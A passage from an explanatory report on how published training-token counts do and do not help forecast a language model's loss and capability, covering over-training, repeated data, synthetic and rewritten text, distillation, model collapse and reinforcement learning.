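A token count adds much less to a forecast of loss if the forecaster already knows the compute. Suppose that a model took 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It must have 1.6 trillion active parameters if it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 400 billion if it was trained on 40 trillion. With compute fixed, more data means a smaller model, so the two effects on loss mostly cancel. The model trained on 40 trillion tokens has a loss 0.013 lower with the original constants, but 0.002 higher with the re-estimated ones. The token count is a good indicator of how expensive the model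 is to run, but which of the two models would predict text better depends on the constants used.

For most closed frontier models, neither the parameter count nor the training compute is public. A token count alone gives the data term of the predicted loss. If the model saw the whole dataset, even the EU's top band implies a maximum for this term, which is 0.094 with the original constants.

A model's price and speed give a rough indication of its parameter count. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) noted that OpenAI served GPT-4o about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and charged a third as much for its output. Using a model of running costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Any such error causes a proportional error in the compute estimate, even if the token count is exact.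 The estimate is also for total parameters, while the compute formula uses active ones.

### Why the token count no longer reveals the model's size

If every developer followed the Chinchilla ratio, a forecaster could divide the token count by 20 to get the number of parameters. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also have to pay to run the model once people use it.

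Running a model takes about 2*N* operations per token, a third of what training takes. Llama 3-70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so once it has processed 45 trillion for users, running it will have taken as much compute as training it. A smaller model takes less compute per token to run, so developers train smaller models on more data than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, which researchers call over-training. The resulting loss is somewhat higher than the same training compute could have achieved.

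Erdil attributes the shift partly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Reasoning models strengthened the incentive, because they may write many tokens for each one the user sees. Developers also learned to train small models to imitate large ones, which made small models more capable.

The table shows tokens per active parameter. The figures from Chinchilla to Kimi K2 come from Epoch AI, and the others follow from the developers' own numbers.

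| Model | Year | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 2021 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 2,462 |

The ratio has risen, but it varies widely among models released at about the same time. Meta trained both of its 2024 models in the table on about 15 trillion tokens, although one has nearly six times as many parameters as the other. At the ratios in the table from Chinchilla onwards, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could have from 4 billion to 500 billion active parameters.

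Mixture-of-experts design, as well as over-training, contributes to the high ratios. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that as mixture-of-experts models use a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token, the best design has more total parameters but fewer active ones. This raises the number of tokens per active parameter even if the developer only wants the lowest loss for its training budget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 673 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio.

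Such models also make it less clear which *N* belongs in the loss formula. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives theoretical limits on error that depend mainly on active parameters. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* instead fits loss to total parameters, with extra terms for the fraction that is active. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the parameter term in the Chinchilla law is 0.094 with active parameters and 0.029 with total parameters. That difference is more than twice the change in predicted loss from increasing training data from 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens.

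Loss can still be predictable when a model is over-trained. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They used small runs to accurately predict the loss of a model trained with 300 times as much compute, on 640 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is far outside the range they tested, in both size and tokens per parameter.

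### What the loss formula assumes

The Chinchilla law assumes a fixed mix of data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted its constants to DeepMind's own collection of web pages, books, news and code. When they repeated part of the analysis on a different web dataset and on code alone, the best balance between parameters and tokens hardly changed. But the constants can change with the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained very small models on web text and on simpler artificial sequences, and found that the exponent for parameters shifted steadily with the unpredictability of the sequences, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

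Nobody outside a frontier laboratory knows the formula's constants for that laboratory's data, so outsiders can't treat a predicted loss of 1.80 as the loss the developer would measure. The formula is better suited to estimating the difference in loss between two models trained on similar data, because the loss floor cancels out.

The law also assumes that every token is new, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. Repeated tokens add as much compute as new ones but reduce loss by less.

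Finally, the constants apply only to the tokenizer used to fit them. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their own law's constants depended on the tokenizer and had no fundamental meaning. If one tokenizer counts a text as 10 trillion tokens and another counts it as 16 trillion, the original Chinchilla constants give data terms of 0.094 and 0.082.

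## Repeated data: tokens seen and unique tokens

A published token total may count the dataset once, or it may count every pass the model made over it. Meta trained Galactica, a science model released in 2022, for 4.25 passes over 106 billion unique tokens, which makes 450 billion tokens seen. The totals on the EU form are closer to unique tokens, but the number of tokens a model "was trained on" in a technical report could be either unique tokens or tokens seen.

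Developers also often repeat only selected domains in pre-training (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*). Good text on mathematics or medicine, for example, is much scarcer than ordinary web pages. Suppose a developer uses 14 trillion tokens of web text once and 1 trillion tokens of curated text six times. The model sees 20 trillion tokens, of which 15 trillion are unique. That is an average of 1.33 epochs, which isn't accurate for either source.

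### The effective-data formula

How much a repeated token is worth determines how much this ambiguity matters. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure it. They assumed that a model learns a fixed share of the information in a token each time it sees it, so every repeat is worth a little less than the one before. Adding up the shrinking values gives the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would lower the loss equally:

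*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *k* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*k*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of epochs after the first, and *k* is a constant that the team estimated at 15.4. At this value, each repeat is worth about 6% less than the previous one. *D*′ can never exceed (1 + *k*)*U*, or 16.4 times the number of unique tokens, however often the developer repeats the data.

A model trained for four passes over 5 trillion unique tokens sees 20 trillion tokens. *R* is 3, and the three repeats are equivalent to 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or 2.73, fresh datasets. Adding the first pass gives 3.73 × 5 trillion, or 18.6 trillion, effective tokens. With 16 passes, the model sees 80 trillion tokens, equivalent to only 53 trillion fresh ones.

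The common rule of thumb that repeating data for up to four epochs is almost as good as using new data comes from the formula. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model made one pass over 178 billion tokens.

The formula is less reliable for heavy repetition. Before fitting it, Muennighoff and colleagues removed outliers in which extra epochs or parameters made the model worse, reasoning that a developer could stop training before that happened. The formula explained 78% of the variation in loss among the 182 remaining runs. But without the outliers, it cannot represent harm from repetition, and it greatly underestimated the loss of models that failed, such as those trained for 44 epochs.

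The constant also varies between sets of experiments. Lovelace and colleagues re-estimated it on their own training runs and on a selection of the 2023 runs that included up to 64 epochs. The table shows what each value implies for a dataset of 5 trillion tokens.

| Constant *k* | Estimated from | Worth of 4 epochs | Worth of 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | Lovelace and colleagues' runs | 17.4 trillion | 38 trillion |
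| 15.4 | 2023 runs, original estimate | 18.6 trillion | 53 trillion |
| 23.8 | 2023 runs, new estimate | 19.1 trillion | 61 trillion |

At four epochs the choice of constant hardly matters. At 16 it changes the answer by a factor of 1.6.

### When repetition does harm

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. This is called overfitting, and it can make the loss on new text rise. Lovelace and colleagues model it directly. They count repeated tokens at full value in the Chinchilla law and then add a penalty. The simplest version is

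penalty = *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique data, because a bigger model can memorise more and a smaller dataset is easier to memorise. A fuller version has four fitted constants, which let the penalty grow faster than in proportion to each of these quantities.

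The experiments covered models from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. The runs that repeated data used at most 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. On those runs, the effective-data formula explained 58% of the variation in loss even with its constant re-estimated, while the simple penalty explained 95% and the fuller one 99%. On the 2023 runs, which the team had not used to develop the penalty, it explained 94% to 96%, compared with 84% to 87% for two versions of the older approach.

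A good fit to past runs is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, so the team also tested the laws' predictions. Each law predicts the best model size and number of epochs for a fixed dataset and compute budget. The team trained a model at each of these predicted settings and measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff and colleagues' law | Overfitting penalty |
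|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 25.31 (280M parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.91 (500M, 7 epochs) | 22.90 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 18.95 (390M, 8 epochs) | 18.65 (550M, 6 epochs) | 18.48 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20.44 (700M, 10 epochs) | 19.34 (950M, 7 epochs) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 epochs) |

The models that followed the penalty law did best in every comparison, both on perplexity and on an average over 19 language tasks. In the last two rows, the models that followed either of the other two laws got worse with twice the compute and the same 500 million tokens, which should concern forecasters who rely on compute.

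Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff's team had used for unrepeated data, which came from another laboratory's runs. Those constants explained 71% of the variation among the team's own single-epoch runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the fitted constants, the team's 2023 law also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

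The harm from repetition depends partly on weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks a model's parameters and so discourages memorisation. Raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut *P* by about 70%. The stronger setting gave a higher loss when the model saw everything once, but a lower loss when data was scarce. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best recommended model had a perplexity of 20.34 under strong weight decay, compared with 23.13 under the standard setting. The EU form does not show which setting a developer used.

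### How many repeats a dataset can take

The effective-data formula uses the same constant for every dataset and every model. Several newer studies suggest that this is wrong.

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple statistical model that the useful number of epochs grows with dataset size. They then trained a language model with 300 million parameters for up to 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. For each dataset, they looked for the number of epochs at which repeated training had only 75% of the value of the same amount of training on fresh text. This number was about five for a billion tokens and grew with the logarithm of dataset size.

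Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated data directly by comparing runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the effective-data formula with its original constant, it would fall to half after about 25 epochs. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check, the model did worse than after a single pass over the same text, which cannot happen under the formula.

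Researchers have disagreed about whether larger models tolerate more or less repetition, and Chai and Xiong attribute most of the conflict to what each study held fixed. When every model had the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on web text. Li and colleagues kept the number of tokens seen per parameter fixed, repeated only one specialised source within a larger mix, and found that the best number of epochs for that source rose slightly with model size. A frontier developer training a larger model may be able to find more web text but not more good mathematics, so its unique data may grow for one source and stay fixed for another.

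A repeat count that works for a small model can fail for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of mathematical and scientific text with general web text. At 50 million parameters, 16 passes over the specialised text gave a lower loss than 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, a very large gap, even though the 8-pass model trained on 1 billion tokens and the 16-pass model on 2 billion. A forecaster who assumed that more tokens meant a better model would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

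Repetition seems to be less harmful when the repeated text is mixed with other text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which draws on more than 2,000 training runs, reports that scarce text can be worth repeating 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with plenty of general text. The kind of text also matters, but the evidence conflicts on how. Chai and Xiong found that repetition did more harm with more predictable text, such as code. Li and colleagues found that the domains their models predicted best could take the most repetition, with mathematics doing best at around five passes. Chai and Xiong repeated a whole dataset, while Li and colleagues repeated part of a mix, which may account for the difference.

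The order in which a model sees repeated text also affects its loss. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher. (Bits per byte is a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.) Both kinds of run had the same number of parameters, unique tokens and tokens seen. Developers can also rewrite scarce text instead of repeating it, which makes the count of unique tokens harder to interpret.

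### Repetition in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning on long reasoning traces (worked solutions), repetition can be better than new data. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the open model Olmo3-7B for the same number of steps each time and varied only the number of unique examples. The model's average score on two competition mathematics exams and a graduate-level science test was 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples. Training for 128 passes over 400 examples beat the single pass by 12 to 26 points, depending on the test.

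Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers, which they did only 24% of the time after one epoch but 89% of the time after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already had from pre-training, but they leave the cause open. Gains for Olmo3-7B levelled off at around 32 to 64 epochs, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 8.

Loss is a poor guide here, because loss on held-out reasoning traces rose with repetition while test scores improved. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, also found that held-out loss rose after too many passes over a small fine-tuning dataset, but their models were too small to show whether test scores would also have worsened. Repetition may also have a hidden drawback. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that when a model was trained nearly eight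 times on each of 579 mathematics solutions, the resulting skill was fragile under later training on other data.

A published total can't show any of this, because 400 examples of at most 10,000 tokens each come to no more than 4 million tokens, too few to change the rounded total for a 10-trillion-token dataset. Developers do repeat fine-tuning data, though usually fewer times than in these experiments. Kopiczko and colleagues list two epochs for Olmo 3 and two to three for DeepSeek-R1.

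### Mistaking one count for the other

Suppose a developer announces "20 trillion tokens" for a model with 400 billion active parameters that made four passes over its data. The figure could count either the tokens seen in training or the unique tokens in the dataset, and the two readings describe very different models.

| What the 20 trillion counts | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | Training compute | Effective data |
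|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass | 5 trillion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 18.6 trillion |
| The dataset once | 20 trillion | 80 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 75 trillion |

The compute estimates differ by a factor of four, or about ten months of growth at the frontier.

Mistaking unique tokens for tokens seen causes a much larger error than the reverse. If the 20 trillion counts every pass and the forecaster assumes it is all new data, the compute estimate is still right and the estimate of effective data is only 7% too high. With the original Chinchilla constants, this changes the predicted loss by less than 0.002. If the 20 trillion is the size of the dataset and the forecaster takes it for the tokens seen, the compute estimate is too low by a factor equal to the number of epochs. If a forecaster can ask a developer only one question about a published total, the most useful question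 is whether it includes repeats. The totals on the EU form don't, so they could be several times lower than the number of tokens seen. They could also be higher, if the developer trained on only part of the data it collected.

### From small models to the frontier

Nearly all these results come from models far smaller than today's. The largest in the 2023 study had 9 billion parameters, and most of the newer studies went no higher than 2 billion. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their law holds at frontier scale.

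The table shows how large the problem is by applying their own fits to a model with 400 billion parameters trained for four passes over 5 trillion unique tokens. Each entry is the predicted increase in loss due to overfitting.

| Version of the penalty | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted constant | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Four fitted constants | 0.116 | 0.0001 |

All four versions explained at least 95% of the variation among small repeated runs, but their predictions for the large model differ by a factor of about 800. The highest prediction is nearly four times the predicted gain from raising a model's training data from 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, and the lowest is negligible. The version with four constants fits the small runs best under either setting, and it produces both the highest and the lowest prediction.

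Small experiments can also mislead because they accidentally change how often data is repeated. A short run to test a data mix may use only part of a scarce source, while the full run goes through it many times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as one reason the best mix in a small experiment often fails at full size, and finds that matching the number of repeats fixes the problem. To make the same correction, an outsider would need the number of repeats for each source, which the EU form doesn't collect.

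The finding most likely to apply to frontier models is that repeating data a few times does little harm. It held for the largest models in these studies, and repetition should become safer as datasets grow and models train on more tokens per parameter. For two to four epochs, a forecaster can reasonably treat all tokens seen as new. Beyond about ten epochs, the published formulas give conflicting predictions even about whether another epoch would help or hurt.

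## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

A developer that runs short of good text can have a model write more instead of training on the same text again. OpenAI reported on the EU form that it trained GPT-6 Astra on synthetic text, images, audio and video. It named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators, along with unnamed internal and third-party models for areas where specialised data is scarce. It gave no amounts, and the form doesn't require any, so synthetic text could be 1% or 60% of the "more than 10 trillion tokens" that OpenAI reported. The form's descriptions of each modality add little, since they mention synthetic data for text and images but only publicly available material for audio and video.

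How much a synthetic token is worth depends on how the model produced it and on what that model already knew.

### Rewriting existing text

In rewriting, a model restates a document according to an instruction, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The developer then trains on the new version, usually mixed with natural text. The token count measures how much the rewriter wrote, which can differ greatly from the amount of source material. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the Wikipedia-style versions averaged 708 tokens and the originals 1,243. At that ratio, adding ten rewrites of every document to a 1-trillion-token collection would bring the total to 6.7 trillion tokens without adding any source material.

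In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and model-written text. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. But with more training data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. A finer search over about 400 models found that the best share of rewritten text was near 30%. The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, which left a lot of room for rewriting to improve it.

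*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) extended the Chinchilla law so that the floor on loss depends on the share of training text that is rewritten. The team fitted the law to small models trained on educational web pages and on rewrites of those pages by SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. It predicted that the best share for general text would rise from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, a budget 33 times the largest in the fit. The team then trained four models with 22 billion parameters at 10²² FLOP, using 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text. The 32% model performed best of the four, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast.

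The table shows losses in bits per byte on some of the test texts, where lower is better.

| Test text | Natural text only | 32% rewritten | The rewriter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average over 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

A third of the average improvement came from code, and the rewrites made no difference on ordinary web pages. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code, which the educational web pages covered poorly. The rewrites therefore seem to have passed on some of what SmolLM2 had learned from other data, which no count of the new model's training data would include. The new model still beat SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth of the training compute, so SmolLM2's ability did not limit the new model's.

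Rewriting can also help when it adds almost no outside information. In a separate experiment, Roberts and colleagues gave each model only 5 billion tokens of natural text. The rewriter was the same size as the model and had trained on the same 5 billion tokens, plus 7 million tokens of another model's rewrites to teach it the task. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, a mixture of natural text and rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew. A developer with little new text and plenty of compute may therefore use a much higher share than 30%.

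Rewriting also takes compute that the 6*ND* formula leaves out. Roberts and colleagues estimate the total as

*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*,

where *N*ᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter and *R* is the rewritten share. The second term covers reading the original and writing the new version. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, 30% of them rewritten, a rewriter with 3 billion parameters would add 0.15% to the compute. A rewriter as large as the model itself would add 20%.

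### New exercises and textbooks

A model can also write text that isn't based on a single source document. Kang and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters write textbook chapters from outlines based on web text. The facts and mistakes in such chapters come mostly from the generator's own training. Models trained only on these textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text. After about 20 billion tokens, a mixture with one-third textbooks led to a lower loss than web text alone, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks still led to a higher one.

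Generated exercises have done better in mathematics. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, extracted concepts from web documents, recombined them into new questions and had open models write the answers. They continued training three Llama models on up to 7.4 million of these examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. Curves fitted to results from smaller amounts of data accurately predicted the final scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.3%.

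By the same curves, going from 4.5 billion to 10 billion tokens would raise the smaller model's score to 64.6%. This large gain would come from adding 5.5 billion tokens, which is 0.055% of a 10-trillion-token dataset and too little to notice in a published total. The curves are less credible far beyond the amount of data the team tested. They level off near 300 billion tokens, 67 times that amount, and at 1 trillion tokens the smaller model's predicted score is higher than the larger one's.

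A model that generates synthetic data can't supply facts it never learned, but a separate check on its output can add information. If a program tests each answer and the developer discards the failures, the remaining text shows which solutions work.

### Imitating a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. This gives the student new information. The student's token count includes the answers but not the teacher's own training data, so it can greatly understate what the student gained. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) cites a scaling law by Busbridge and colleagues for dividing compute between training the teacher and training the student. An outsider would need to know the teacher's compute to use this law.

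The amounts of text can be tiny. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the solutions would total 400 million tokens, or 0.004% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. Outside mathematics, Google's Gemma-3-12B got worse in every area tested, while Qwen3-14B got worse on many tasks but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Qwen3-14B being from the same model family as Qwen3-32B.

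The names of OpenAI's generators show that GPT-6 Astra learned partly from strong models, but a stronger generator doesn't always produce better training data. Kang and colleagues compared three Llama models as rewriters. The 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 3-billion model, but the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion model and was worse for one style of rewriting.

### Model collapse

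If models are trained on other models' output, errors could build up over generations. Suppose a "model" is a bell curve fitted to 100 measurements, and the next model is a bell curve fitted to 100 random draws from the first. The variance of such a sample is on average 1% smaller than that of its source. If each generation is trained only on output from the one before, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of the original. With more generations it approaches zero, and rare cases disappear first.

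Shumailov and colleagues (2023) called this process model collapse and also observed it when they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessor's text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse depends on discarding the real data. If each generation instead trains on the real data and all earlier generations' output, the damage stays limited. In the bell-curve example, the expected variance then never falls more than about 0.6% below that of the first fit.

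Adding real data may not always prevent collapse. Kang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse in a model with 124 million parameters. In their own larger experiments, Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rewritten text, but mixtures with synthetic textbooks showed some of the expected harm, especially with small data budgets. They tested only one generation of synthetic data, whereas GPT-6 Astra learned from models that may themselves have learned from synthetic data.

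This evidence doesn't justify a general discount for synthetic text, since developers mix it with natural text and can filter out bad output. It does make the synthetic share of a dataset harder to define. The EU form covers synthetic data that the developer created or commissioned, so AI-written pages collected by a crawler count as web data. Roberts and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only web pages from before 2023, but developers can't do this if they want their models to have current knowledge.

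### What a published share would be worth

If developers published a synthetic share, a forecaster could try to convert synthetic tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis provide a formula for this:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/(*D* + η*D*′)ᵝ

Here *D* is the number of fresh tokens, *D*′ is the number of rewritten or repeated tokens, and η is the value of one rewritten or repeated token, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as fresh). They estimated η from models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that it falls with larger models, more fresh tokens per parameter, and more rewritten or repeated tokens. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their constants imply that unlimited rewriting is worth at most 0.7 times the fresh dataset, while unlimited repetition is worth 4 times the fresh dataset.

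Suppose a developer reports 10 trillion text tokens, 30% of them rewritten, for a model with 400 billion active parameters. The table shows the Chinchilla law's data term, with the original constants, under different assumptions about the rewritten text.

| Assumption | Equivalent fresh text | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites add almost nothing (formula of Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis) | 7 trillion tokens | 0.104 |
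| Rewrites are as good as fresh text | 10 trillion tokens | 0.094 |
| The mixture is 5 times as efficient (low end for Kang and colleagues) | 50 trillion tokens | 0.060 |
| The mixture is 10 times as efficient (high end for Kang and colleagues) | 100 trillion tokens | 0.049 |

The estimates span 0.055, nearly twice the predicted gain from increasing training data from 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. A forecaster who learned the share wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the forecast.

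Both ends of the table are probably too extreme. The top row extrapolates from models less than a six-hundredth of the size. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis expected rewriting to stop helping at 7 billion parameters and above, but it clearly helped Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model. The bottom rows rely on a comparison with unfiltered web text, and Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped less when they started from a stronger dataset. Their large run is also far from frontier practice. At 10²² FLOP, a 22-billion-parameter model trains on about 75 billion tokens, which is 3 to 4 tokens per parameter, compared with 673 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

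The share of synthetic data would be more useful if developers also disclosed its subject and the kind of synthetic text. In the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, replacing all the natural text with rewrites cut the loss on mathematics answers from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte and on code from 1.04 to 0.53. For general text, the best synthetic share was well below 100%. A high share of synthetic mathematics would therefore be a reason to expect a model to be better at mathematics, even if the effect on average loss is unclear. But if frontier developers all settle on similar shares, the figure will be of little use in distinguishing their models.

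### Why reinforcement learning is missing from the total

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies problems and a way to check solutions, and the model produces its own training text. In a common method, the model attempts each problem 16 times. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the developer subtracts the group's average from each reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training program then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

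A developer could leave these attempts out of its EU total as "dynamic datasets". OpenAI's filing for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learn to think before they answer through reinforcement learning, but gives no amounts.

Counting the problems used in RL would hardly help forecast a model's capabilities. Cheng and colleagues ran RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. The model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step for 200 steps, which came to 1.6 million attempts and up to 27 billion tokens. Training ten times as long would not have changed the number of problems.

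Adding those 27 billion tokens to the pre-training count would also be misleading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information each kind of training provides. A token of pre-training text gives the model roughly 3 bits of new information for most of training. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, which may be 10,000 tokens long, or more than a million on the hardest tasks. The reward gives less if success is very likely or very unlikely.

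By that measure, the 1.6 million attempts contained no more information than about half a million tokens of ordinary text. Yet the training clearly improved the models' mathematics, and that little web text would not have. The essay acknowledges that some information is much more useful than the rest, and suggests that RL produces deep skill in the tasks it covers but less breadth. A forecaster therefore has no good way to convert RL tokens into pre-training tokens, and needs to treat RL separately.

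### How ability grows with reinforcement learning

For a fixed model and set of problems, RL can be quite predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study it and fitted an S-shaped curve:

*S* = *S*₀ + (*A* − *S*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*S* is the share of held-out problems solved after RL compute *C*, *S*₀ is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results over the next 50,000. The team added compute by making more passes through the same roughly 53,000 problems. Unlike repeated text, a repeated problem gives the model new attempts to learn from.

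The ceiling depends on technical choices that outsiders can't see. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, with no change to the data. Methods that did better at first sometimes had lower ceilings. A developer can fit such a curve early in its own run, but an outsider who knows only the number of problems can't.

Pre-training data still matters because it affects how much a model gains from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pre-training loss almost always scored higher after the same amount of RL. At the largest RL budget, the rank correlation between pre-training loss and score was −0.99. Models that had seen more pre-training tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase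 in RL compute (correlation 0.84). The pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter language model tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

There is some evidence of the same effect in commercial models. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that lowering the pre-training loss of a coding model from the company Cursor improved its performance after RL. A token count can therefore help predict how well a model could perform after RL, but the forecaster also needs to know how much RL the developer did.

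That amount varies widely. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pre-trained model as Composer 1, and post-training took more compute than pre-training. An estimate of Composer 1.5's compute from its pre-training tokens would miss more than half the total. The estimate would also be the same for Composer 1, although Composer 1.5 is considerably better at difficult coding tasks.

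Public figures are too sparse to fill this gap. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows steady gains from RL, including on tasks the model hadn't trained on, but measures RL in training steps. Converting steps to FLOP requires knowing the number and length of the attempts in each step. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on RL scaling as thin and argues that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. If so, even a published RL compute figure would need adjusting for the model's date.

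## Data quality and composition

Developers discard most of the text they collect, and discarding more can make a model better. A model trained on fewer but better-chosen tokens can therefore outperform one trained on more.

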